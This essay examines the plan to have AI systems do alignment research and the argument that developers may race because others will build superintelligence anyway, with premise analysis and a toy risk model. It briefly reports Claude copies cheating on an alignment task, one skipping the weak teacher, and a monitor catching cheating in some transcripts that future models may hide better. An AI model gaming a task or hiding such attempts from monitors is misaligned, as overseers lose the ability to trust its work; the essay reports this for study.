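# The "others will build it anyway" defense of using AI to align AI

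## Using AI to align AI, and the complaint that it licenses a race

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Developers now rely on human judgment for much of this work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind of answer they preferred. This method works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

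They may lose that ability with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. If such a system wrote a million lines of code that nobody could follow, no human grader could tell whether the code did what its users wanted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks superintelligence may be less than a decade away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. His definition sets a somewhat lower bar, requiring systems to be smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions.

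Automated alignment is a proposal to have AI systems do most of the research needed to align more capable AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both count on it to some degree. Critics complain that it licenses a race by giving developers a reason, or an excuse, to rush toward superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. The usual reply is that others will build superintelligence anyway.

### The plan, step by step

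The best-known version of the plan came from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company announced a team named Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the core technical problems and a promise of a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) OpenAI admitted that it had no way of steering a superintelligence or of keeping one from going rogue. It proposed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and put that system to work on the problem. The steps are these:

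1. Train an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person. People find research hard to grade, so other AI systems help them grade it, a method that goes by the name of scalable oversight. The developers also have to find out how lessons from the graded tasks carry over to tasks that nobody can grade.
2. Check that the system deserves trust. Automated tools search its behavior and its internal workings for signs of trouble. To test the tools themselves, researchers train some misaligned models on purpose and see whether the tools catch them.
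3. Run a great many copies of the system on alignment research.
4. Have those copies align the next, somewhat more capable generation, which does the same for its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike explained the third and fourth steps to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He expected AI to take over one type of task after another, and wanted it to reach 99 or 99.9 percent of them, because the tasks left to people limit how much a team can produce. If people still have to do one task in a hundred, a team of fixed size can support at most about a hundred times its old output; at one in a thousand, the limit is about a thousand times. This calculation leaves out the time people would spend checking the AI's work. Leike expected the first automated researchers to align the next version of themselves rather than start on superintelligence.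 That next version could then bring more brainpower to the problem.

Leike now works at Anthropic and holds much the same view. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) writes that people have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it even more than they trust themselves. He considers this far easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, because alignment researchers can read and understand the work of a system at their own level. He also argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, a system that matches them can too.

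In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) compared a chain in which A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D to a game of telephone. He objected that each generation inherits the flaws of the last, and that at every link the weaker party has to judge the stronger. The dispute is over whether alignment that is good enough at human level holds up along the chain or decays. The experiments Anthropic has published so far each test a single link.

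OpenAI's team lasted ten months, though interest in using AI to align AI continued after it. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...*, cites half a dozen sources who said the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

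### What the developers plan in 2026

OpenAI still intends to automate research, but it describes the goal differently. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still required at least one human intervention. The company wants a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

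In 2023 OpenAI aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. It now aims to build an automated researcher for deep learning in general, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing tests of the idea. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes giving nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude a small version of the superintelligence problem, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week. The nine Claudes reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method then failed to produce a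 statistically significant gain on one of Anthropic's production models. Some of the Claudes also tried to cheat, including one that skipped the weak teacher and told the student to pick the most common answer.

A larger trial followed in August. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the alignment tests, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The company wrote that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly. The trial is a small-scale version of the plan's fourth step and the best evidence yet that one model can align a stronger one, but it covers only failures that people already know how to measure. A monitor also found attempts at cheating in 2.4 percent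 of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study, and Anthropic warns that future models may hide such attempts better.

Google DeepMind agrees that automation can speed up alignment research but treats it as a supporting tool. DeepMind itself contrasts this approach with OpenAI's, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still refer readers to the DeepMind safety team's 2025 paper for the team's overall vision.

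At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei also delayed the main training run of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. Both companies still intend to continue. Altman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and Anthropic's run now begins in January.

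### Why the plan needs powerful AI

An AI system has to be good at research before it can take over research, and until recently none was. According to Leike, Claude wrote little of his team's research code at the start of 2025 and almost all of it a year later. Only systems at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable at a given time, can do this. The fourth step also requires systems close to the frontier, because the chain is safest when each generation is only a little weaker than the one it aligns. A system two or three generations behind would face the capability gap that the plan tries to avoid.

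So the plan suits a leading developer, a company whose best AI system is ahead of nearly all its rivals' systems. Such a company could use its lead, the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, to work on alignment.

An AI able to do alignment research can usually do capabilities research too, the work of making AI systems more powerful, because much of the labor is identical. Leike told Filan that he divided alignment tasks into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing experiments, running them and reading the results, and questions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would improve scalable oversight. He expected the field to automate the first kind anyway, and saw his own team's job as automating the second. Mowshowitz said more bluntly that a human-level alignment researcher is also a human-level capabilities researcher. Some readers of OpenAI's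 announcement disagreed, pointing out that AI had mastered chess and then language without the general intelligence that experts once thought necessary. But alignment research is a much broader job than chess, and OpenAI's present goal of one system for both kinds of research suggests that the company does not expect to separate them.

Leike granted that such a system could help to train a more capable successor, but replied that large training runs take months, leaving time to use the system for alignment work, and that nobody knew how many easy efficiency gains remained. He added that alignment would benefit more than capabilities if AI helped both equally, because fewer people work on it. This argument depends on what "equally" means. Suppose that 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. The ratio would go from 1 to 10 to nearly even if AI added the equivalent of 10,000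 researchers to each side, but would not change if AI made everyone ten times as productive. Whoever owns the chips mostly decides which of these happens.

Simon Lermen, a critic of the plan, expects AI to speed up capabilities research first, because success there is easier to specify and verify. In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* (2025), he cites AI's record in chip design and in speeding up matrix multiplication. Newer figures fit his view. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude speeds up a piece of AI-training code about 52-fold, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic agrees that alignment problems are often "fuzzier". But its nine Claudes did very well on an alignment problem once it came with a score, so what matters seems to be whether people can measure success, and in some alignment research they can. Leike's team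 spent much of 2025 on fuzzy tasks and, by his account, made little progress on them.

### The licensing charge

Critics press the charge in three forms, and a reader can accept one without the others.

The plan requires capability advances. A developer that wants an automated alignment researcher has to build a system close to the one it fears, and can describe each step toward it as safety work. Mowshowitz worried that the whole project was "capabilities in disguise", whether or not anyone intended it so. Forum critics of an earlier OpenAI plan had imagined how a well-meaning researcher might end up doing this. The researcher reasons that the current model doubles the speed of alignment research, a slightly larger one might multiply it by ten, and every model so far has been safe, so the larger one is worth training. The same reasoning then applies to the next size up. The plan does need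 more capable systems, and its supporters don't deny it. But that doesn't mean it calls for endless scaling. A developer could stop at a system of about human ability and use its time and chips for alignment, though the critics doubt that any developer would.

Lermen suggests that the plan's main effect may be to give the people who advance capabilities "a story to tell to worried people". He thinks it is a poor story because so much has to go right. Progress must be slow enough to leave a period in which AI can help, the AI must be good at alignment before it is dangerous, and people must know what to ask it for. The problem must also yield to large amounts of ordinary labor. Lermen suspects that it is more like sand over bedrock, where anyone can shovel the sand but only a genius could break the rock. A reader who largely agreed added that skilled people would have to check all the results,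 and guessed that the speedup was unlikely to exceed threefold.

It is hard to establish whether the story calms anyone, and Lermen offers no example. The closest is the Superalignment team. Even Mowshowitz, who thought the plan would probably fail, warmly praised the announcement for the resources it promised, which the company then did not deliver. The episode shows that a safety plan can earn a company credit in advance, but not that the company would have moved more slowly without that credit.

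The remaining complaint is that the promise of AI help later gives developers an excuse to leave alignment unsolved now. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called OpenAI's 2023 plan a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The commenter thought an ethical company would stop capabilities research until it had alignment methods that experts and the public trusted. The plan instead let OpenAI argue that it had to push ahead to build the automated researcher that would protect everyone from what it was building. Anthropic's experiments make it hard to say that developers are using the plan as an excuse for doing nothing. But developers are still scaling while the central problem remains open. Leike, who is among the most optimistic about solving it, wrote in January 2026 that "to this day it is an unsolved problem".

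Lermen also predicts that even if a period for AI-assisted alignment arrives, most companies will use it to rush ahead. Supporters of the plan make much the same prediction but treat it as a reason to pursue the plan. Another reader replied to the forum commenter that OpenAI assumed reckless hackers would eventually create an unsafe system if it did not create a safe one. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one which merely "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

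The defense is that others would race toward superintelligence whatever any one developer did, and that automated alignment is a way of coping with that race rather than a cause of it.

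## What the defense claims, premise by premise

People usually give the defense in a sentence or two, which hides how many separate claims it makes. With "we" standing for whoever offers it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Others will race toward superintelligence whatever we do.
2. Our taking part adds little to the speed or danger of that race.
3. In a race, automated alignment is the best safety plan available.
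4. Carrying out that plan requires being at or near the frontier.
5. So taking part is better than abstaining.

Premise 1 gets most of the attention, but premise 2 is the stronger claim. Suppose several companies would reach superintelligence in 2030 with us in the race and in 2033 without us. Premise 1 is true because the others race whatever we do, but premise 2 is false because our taking part leaves everyone three fewer years for safety work. Premise 2 is rarely true when premise 1 is false, since a race to which a developer adds little would go on without it.

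Even if all four premises are true, they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. Even a "little" harm matters when the danger is human extinction, so the good we do by taking part has to outweigh it. We also have to carry out the plan when the time comes, and Lermen predicts that most companies will rush ahead instead. Finally, the conclusion covers only two options, but a company could also take part slowly, or take part while campaigning for a law that would stop everyone, including itself.

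### What would prove each premise wrong

Premise 1 is very strong because "whatever we do" covers warning the public, proposing an agreement and supporting a law, as well as quitting. The premise would be false if rivals slowed down because a leading developer had, or if states made a deal and kept it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects it. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation changes what the market rewards. He also notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably when Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Their responses fall far short of a slowdown, but they fit poorly with the claim that rivals will go at full speed no matter what anyone suggests. Anthropic's delay of its main training run is a small test of the premise, but six weeks is too short to tell a rival's reaction from an ordinary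 gap between releases.

Testing premise 2 means estimating the baseline, which is what would happen if the developer did not take part. Nobody can observe this directly. But if the premise were false, rivals would move up their releases in response to the developer's, copy its methods, or raise money by pointing to its success.

Premise 3 is a comparison, so showing that automated alignment will probably fail does not refute it. A critic has to show that something else would do better, or that the plan is worse than having no plan. It could be worse if automated researchers produced incorrect work that convinced their human reviewers, because developers would then go ahead with confidence they would otherwise lack. The words "in a race" also exclude a coordinated slowdown from the comparison, so a reader who doubts premise 1 has no reason to accept the ranking.

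Premise 4 would be false if researchers could do the important alignment work on weaker models and the results held up on the strongest ones. There is more evidence about this premise than about the others.

### The defense in Anthropic's words

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) relies mostly on premise 4. The company wrote that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier models. It forecast rapid progress and said that it might have preferred a transition that took centuries, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

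Anthropic also saw the problem with premise 2 and worried that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology. As one response, it said, it used the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

That policy suited a company that did not want to set the pace. By September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends being in front with what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. He says this works best for the leading company, but grants that "being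 ahead also accelerates the field". He therefore defends the claim that Anthropic makes the overall risk lower than it would be without the company, rather than premise 2 as stated. His claim can hold even if Anthropic does a good deal of harm, as long as the benefits are larger.

The plainest wording of the defense is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document that Anthropic uses in training to shape Claude's values. *Claude's Constitution* calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. It later describes the strategy as a bet that participating is better than abstaining, which is almost exactly line 5. It adds that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more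 caution and less commercial pressure.

The constitution states this as a conditional and does not argue that the condition holds. Amodei has done so elsewhere. *The Adolescence of Technology* calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable", and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that not building AI may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But the second essay also calls for slowing down and proposes a plan for companies, and then governments, to do so together. Amodei evidently thinks that somebody will build powerful AI but that people can still choose how fast. This claim is weaker than premise 1 and does not justify a company going at full speed.

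Anthropic applies the argument to slowing down as well as to quitting. In February 2026, it dropped its safety policy's promise to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whether or not its rivals did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while more careful companies could no longer do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this argument as the company's main justification for dropping the promise.

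### A more pessimistic defender

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, and is one of the constitution's two lead authors. He publicly explained the move when he left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He agrees with the critics about most things. He thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

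Carlsmith also doesn't think that anyone has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could find. In his description, people either get lucky, because aligning superintelligence turns out not to need much new science, or they get AI systems to do the science. Those systems would be new and poorly understood, and some might be working against their users. People would struggle to check the systems' work, and would be under intense commercial and political pressure throughout. So Carlsmith only barely accepts premise 3. He regards automated alignment as the best hope if luck fails, but nowhere near good enough.

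He thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk of building it, for Anthropic or anyone else. In his view, the only justification that could work is premise 1, that someone else would build it instead. He warns that people can easily abuse this argument when they really want to take part. He adds that stopping everyone from building superintelligence until the science is much better would, at least in principle, solve the problem.

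If everyone else agreed to stop, Carlsmith would have no case for building superintelligence, but Amodei would still have part of his. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely.

Carlsmith nevertheless expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. A frontier company can study its own models and publish the results, show the public when those models behave alarmingly, set an example for the industry and support regulation. It can also switch to a large program of automated alignment research at the right moment. He thinks these opportunities outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic. But he admits that he is less sure than he would like to be, and that a fair comparison would have to consider what Anthropic's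 staff would otherwise be doing.

Carlsmith also distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. This is a serious problem for the defense, because moving most of a company's chips from new products to alignment could have such a cost. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and give its alignment research away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

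### Four ways to use the argument

How much of the argument a person needs depends on who "we" are.

Suppose a university group builds no frontier models but plants errors in AI-written alignment research to see whether AI reviewers catch them. The group needs to believe only that developers will probably try automated alignment, which makes it worth knowing how the method fails. It doesn't need premise 3, because if automated alignment is a bad plan, demonstrating this is very useful. Premise 2 still applies a little, because the group might publish a trick that also speeds up capabilities research, or make the plan look more respectable than it is.

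For a safety employee at a lab, premise 1 is only the claim that the lab will go on without them, which is plainly true for most employees. The employee also has to show that their own work does more good than harm. Carlsmith makes this argument about his own job. If Anthropic turned out to be harmful on balance, he would not consider that a decisive reason against taking the job. He accepts that, as a first approximation, anyone who joins a harmful institution strengthens whatever it is doing, but he thinks a particular job can be an exception. The employee also has to count less obvious harms, because joining gives the company credibility, takes talent from elsewhere and may distort the employee's own judgment. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being and acknowledged the conflict of interest.

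This reasoning does not apply to the employer. Even if each of a thousand employees is right that the lab would continue without them, the lab may still be making the world more dangerous.

The lab needs all four premises, or something close to them. Of the four parties, only the lab adds a competitor to the race, so it has to show that the race would go on without it and that its contribution to the race is small, or at least smaller than the good it does. It must also show that this good depends on building frontier models. If the lab's main benefit came from publishing alignment research on small models, it could leave the race and still provide that benefit.

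Finally, an official might negotiate an international halt to superintelligence while funding alignment research in case the talks fail. This official does not think the race is inevitable, but if the talks have a 30 percent chance of success, it is sensible to prepare for the other 70 percent. A lab has to give the 30 percent more weight, because building superintelligence may lower that chance. The official only has to take care that the preparations do not undermine the talks.

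| Who uses the argument | 1: Others will race anyway | 2: We add little | 3: Best plan in a race | 4: Needs the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researcher | A race is likely enough to matter | Only for what they publish | No; developers need only be likely to try it | No |
| Safety employee | The lab will go on without them | For their own work, not the lab's | Only if they work on automated alignment | Their job must be hard to do outside |
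| Frontier lab | Yes | Yes, or the good must outweigh the harm | Yes, unless it relies on other benefits | Yes |
| Planner | A race is possible | Only for the effect on efforts to stop it | As a fallback | No, unless the fallback includes building |

Anthropic's statement about preparing for the outcomes it anticipates is the planner's argument. Alone, it supports funding alignment research and planning for trouble. It supports building the models only when combined with premise 4.

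### Does alignment research need frontier models?

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for thinking so:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and corrects its own answers by reference to written principles. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.
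- Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably take large models.

According to a footnote, researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings or retrain it need the model itself, not just paid access to someone else's. Anthropic concluded that it had to develop its own model.

Anthropic made one large exception. Its researchers planned to study deception by deliberately training deceptive tendencies into models, and the company said they should use small models that could not cause serious harm. This exception covers the misaligned test models in the second step of the automated alignment plan.

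The footnote is also out of date, because developers now release strong open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and retrain. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that open-weight models put safety work "in many hands", but concedes that they carry real risks of misuse and that nobody can take a release back. The lab releases open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in the argument.

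So a researcher can now have full access to a model without building one, if they are willing to wait. Amodei's view of current models suggests that the researcher would lose little by waiting. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because trying to fix alignment with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the models of September 2026 an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If the institute's estimate holds for abilities other than hacking, anyone will be able to download models about as good as those by the spring of 2027. If Amodei is right, most of what such models could teach about alignment would still be left to learn after that half-year wait.

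Anthropic's own experiments show that a delay would matter for some research but not all of it. An outside group could probably have run most of the nine-Claude trial, since it can rent capable models, many university laboratories could afford the $18,000, and the student did not have to be a frontier model. But the group could not have learned that the winning method brought no significant gain on a production model, which was perhaps the study's most important result.

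The August trial, in which Claude repaired a stronger model, is harder to copy, because outsiders would not normally get such an early version of a new model. They could try something similar with an open-weight model if its developer released an early version. That experiment would show whether one model can align a stronger one in general, but not whether the next frontier model was safe, and it would not repair that model.

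Much alignment research can therefore still be done after a delay of some months. Researchers can develop ways to read a model's internal workings, test detection tools on deliberately misaligned models, and find out how AI reviewers go wrong. Work that cannot be delayed includes studying behavior that first appears in the newest models, checking that a method still works on them, and building the fix into the version people will use. Anthropic made this last point in 2023, when it wrote that research alone was not enough and that an organization must also know how to put the results into real systems quickly. The fourth step of automated alignment depends on work that cannot be delayed, because whoever aligns the next generation of AI needs access to it.

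Faster progress would strengthen premise 4. A six-month delay means a modest gap in ability when AI improves slowly, but a very large one when AI helps build its own successors, which Amodei thinks has begun. Alignment methods from the older models might then arrive too late or no longer work.

But the premise says "at or near the frontier", and being near it is often enough. None of Anthropic's four reasons requires a company to lead, and Anthropic's early policy of holding Claude back was consistent with all of them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* warns that a company that pauses would lose its ability to do safety research, which is also too strong. Such a company would keep its models and, for a while, its staff. By the institute's estimate, a company at the frontier that stopped today would, for another four to seven months, still have a better model than anyone could download. Its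 ability to do useful research would decline over time, and faster if its revenue fell, because revenue pays for much of that research.

There is one more gap between premise 4 and the conclusion. The premise shows that people who care about safety need access to frontier models, but they could get it through another company instead of building their own. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators mainly check a company's safety practices and help assess its models, but similar access could serve alignment research too. However, the company decides how much access to give. Altman said that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that the pilot program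 appears much more restrictive. Until a law or a binding contract guarantees that access, a safety group that wants to be certain of having a frontier model still has to build one.

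## Counterfactual impact: what one developer adds to the race

A safety-minded group that builds its own frontier model gets the access it wants, but it also becomes one more competitor. Premise 2 of the defense is that this adds little to the speed or danger of the race. Testing that premise requires estimating the group's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the world in which it takes part and the baseline, in which it stays out. A famous discovery has almost no counterfactual impact if a rival would have made it a week later, while publishing an obscure trick that halves the cost of training may have a large one.

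Another well-funded developer that joins the race can increase the risk from superintelligence by bringing it forward, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. It can also change who gets there first, which matters if some developers are more careful than others. Its work also has spillovers, which are effects on the speed or safety of its rivals. Rivals who copy a better training method go faster, which shortens the time to prepare even further, but they become less dangerous if they copy a safety method that they would not have developed themselves.

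### A toy model

A simple formula makes these effects comparable. The numbers below only illustrate how the effects combine and are not estimates. "Risk" means the probability that superintelligence leads to a catastrophe.

If the developer abstains, the risk is r0. If it takes part, the risk is

q·r1 + (1 − q)(r0 − s) + k·d

where

- q is the chance that the developer builds superintelligence first;
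- r1 is the risk if it does;
- s is the safety spillover, meaning how much its safety work lowers the risk when a rival comes first;
- d is the number of months by which taking part brings superintelligence forward, including any speed that rivals gain from the developer's work;
- k is the risk that each lost month adds.

Suppose r0 is 30 percent, r1 is 20 percent, q is 25 percent, s is one percentage point and k is half a point. The developer comes first a quarter of the time, which contributes 5 points of risk. A rival comes first the rest of the time, with a risk of 29 percent, which adds 21.75 points. Before counting any acceleration, the total is 26.75 percent, or 3.25 points less than if the developer had stayed out. At half a point a month, 6.5 months of acceleration would cancel this reduction. So taking part lowers the risk by 1.75 points if it brings superintelligence forward by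 3 months, and raises the risk by 2.75 points if it brings superintelligence forward by 12 months.

In general, taking part breaks even when d equals [q(r0 − r1) + (1 − q)s] / k. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even acceleration, in months |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| The developer is no safer than its rivals (r1 = 30%) | 1.5 |
| The developer has an even chance of being first (q = 50%) | 11 |
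| Rivals copy none of its safety work (s = 0) | 5 |
| Each lost month adds twice as much risk (k = 1 point) | 3.25 |
| Each lost month adds half as much risk (k = 0.25 points) | 13 |

Automated alignment affects the formula mainly through r1. If the plan works, a careful developer that reaches superintelligence first can use it, and r1 is well below r0. Lermen and Mowshowitz expect the plan to fail. If they are right, r1 is close to r0 and the developer gains little by winning. Defenders tend to argue that d is small. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, estimates that one company's withdrawal would slow AI only slightly. Carlsmith's comparison of today's AI industry with one without Anthropic is an informal version of the whole calculation. Some people will reject the calculation whatever the result, because they think it is wrong to impose a deadly risk on others even if someone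 else would otherwise impose a larger one.

The formula assumes the developer takes its chance of winning evenly from all its rivals. Suppose there are two rivals with equal chances, a careful one with a risk of 20 percent and a careless one with a risk of 40 percent, so r0 is still 30 percent. If our developer wins only when the careful rival would otherwise have won, it replaces one careful company with another, and the break-even point falls to 1.5 months. If it wins only when the careless rival would otherwise have won, the break-even point rises to 11.5 months. So a new safety-minded lab that draws its staff and customers mainly from the next most careful lab does much less good than the basic formula implies.

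A developer can also take part without trying to lead. Suppose it stays a little behind the frontier, which cuts its chance of being first to 10 percent and its acceleration to one month. With the other inputs unchanged, the developer lowers the risk by 1.4 points. A developer at the frontier, with a 25 percent chance of being first and six months of acceleration, lowers it by 0.25 points.

### Two problems with the baseline

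Suppose three companies would each reach superintelligence in 2030, and nobody else would until 2034. If any one of the three quits, the other two still get there in 2030, so each company can truthfully tell its staff that leaving the race would not delay superintelligence. But together the three bring it forward by four years, even though their individual effects add up to zero.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint effect in game theory. Each company's share is the change it makes by joining, averaged over every order in which the companies could join. Here, the first company to join causes all four years of acceleration and the others add nothing. Each of the three companies joins first in a third of the orders, so each one's share is 16 months.

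The right figure depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to quit alone should use zero, since its exit would cause no delay. A government considering a rule for all three should use four years. The 16-month figure may be useful for dividing the blame, but not for predicting the result of any particular choice.

Funders can make the same argument as companies. An early investor in Anthropic has written that the company would have raised just as much money without its safety-minded backers, and perhaps on better terms. This may well be true of each backer, and would remain true if all the other investors said the same.

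The second problem is that a developer's past actions become part of its baseline. Suppose a developer enters the race five years before superintelligence would arrive. In each of those years it brings the arrival forward by another 3 months, because rivals copy its methods and raise money by pointing to its success. With the other inputs from the toy model, the total acceleration of 15 months adds 7.5 points of risk, which outweighs the developer's benefit of 3.25 points, so it should never have entered.

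But suppose the developer did enter, and reconsiders at the start of the fourth year. Quitting can't undo the 9 months of acceleration it has already caused. Staying would add only 6 more months, which is below the break-even point of 6.5, so staying now lowers the risk and is the right choice. The developer may also be right that its rivals will race whatever it does, but they are racing as fast as they are partly because of its first three years.

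A developer can easily make the mistake of weighing only the coming year's 3 months against the whole benefit of staying in. If it does, it will decide to continue every year, including the first. A company deciding whether to continue can take its rivals' current speed as given, but this doesn't work for someone judging whether joining the race was a good strategy, or thinking of founding another safety-minded lab.

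### How far behind the followers are

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much leaders speed up their rivals. A leading developer can't directly bring AI progress forward by much more than its lead. If it vanished and its rivals kept their present pace, they would reach its current level after a delay roughly equal to that lead. Any further acceleration must come from speeding up its rivals.

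The leading AI developers have only short leads over one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on the group's index of general capability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1, a slightly older Anthropic model. If one of these three companies had left the race that month, the other two would have kept the frontier about where it was.

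The gap is wider between these companies, whose models are closed, and the developers of open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first public closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship open-weight models had similar gaps at release, including 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

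Other measurements range from three months to ten:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months as of October 2025. For the period since January 2026, Epoch AI puts it at four.
- In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.
- The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months in cybersecurity is down from six to ten through most of 2025, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports.
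- *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag is four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones.

Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the fairer test. Raschka also points out that leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make all these figures too low.

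These estimates may also be too low because they all look backward, to when the frontier was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. On Raschka's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model 368. The frontier covered that distance in roughly three months, but if open-weight models improve half as fast, they will need about six. A leader thinking of stopping needs to know the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure in advance.

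None of this establishes that leaders speed up followers. Followers may stay a steady distance behind because the leaders' progress helps them, or because they advance at the same pace on their own. Distinguishing between these explanations requires looking at how followers catch up.

### What followers take from leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep pace with them. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such a lab wouldn't need the leaders if it could invent better methods itself, but Epoch doubts that poorer labs innovate faster than richer ones, because testing whether a new method still works in large models takes a lot of computing power. The remaining options are to copy the leaders' methods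 and to train on their models' answers.

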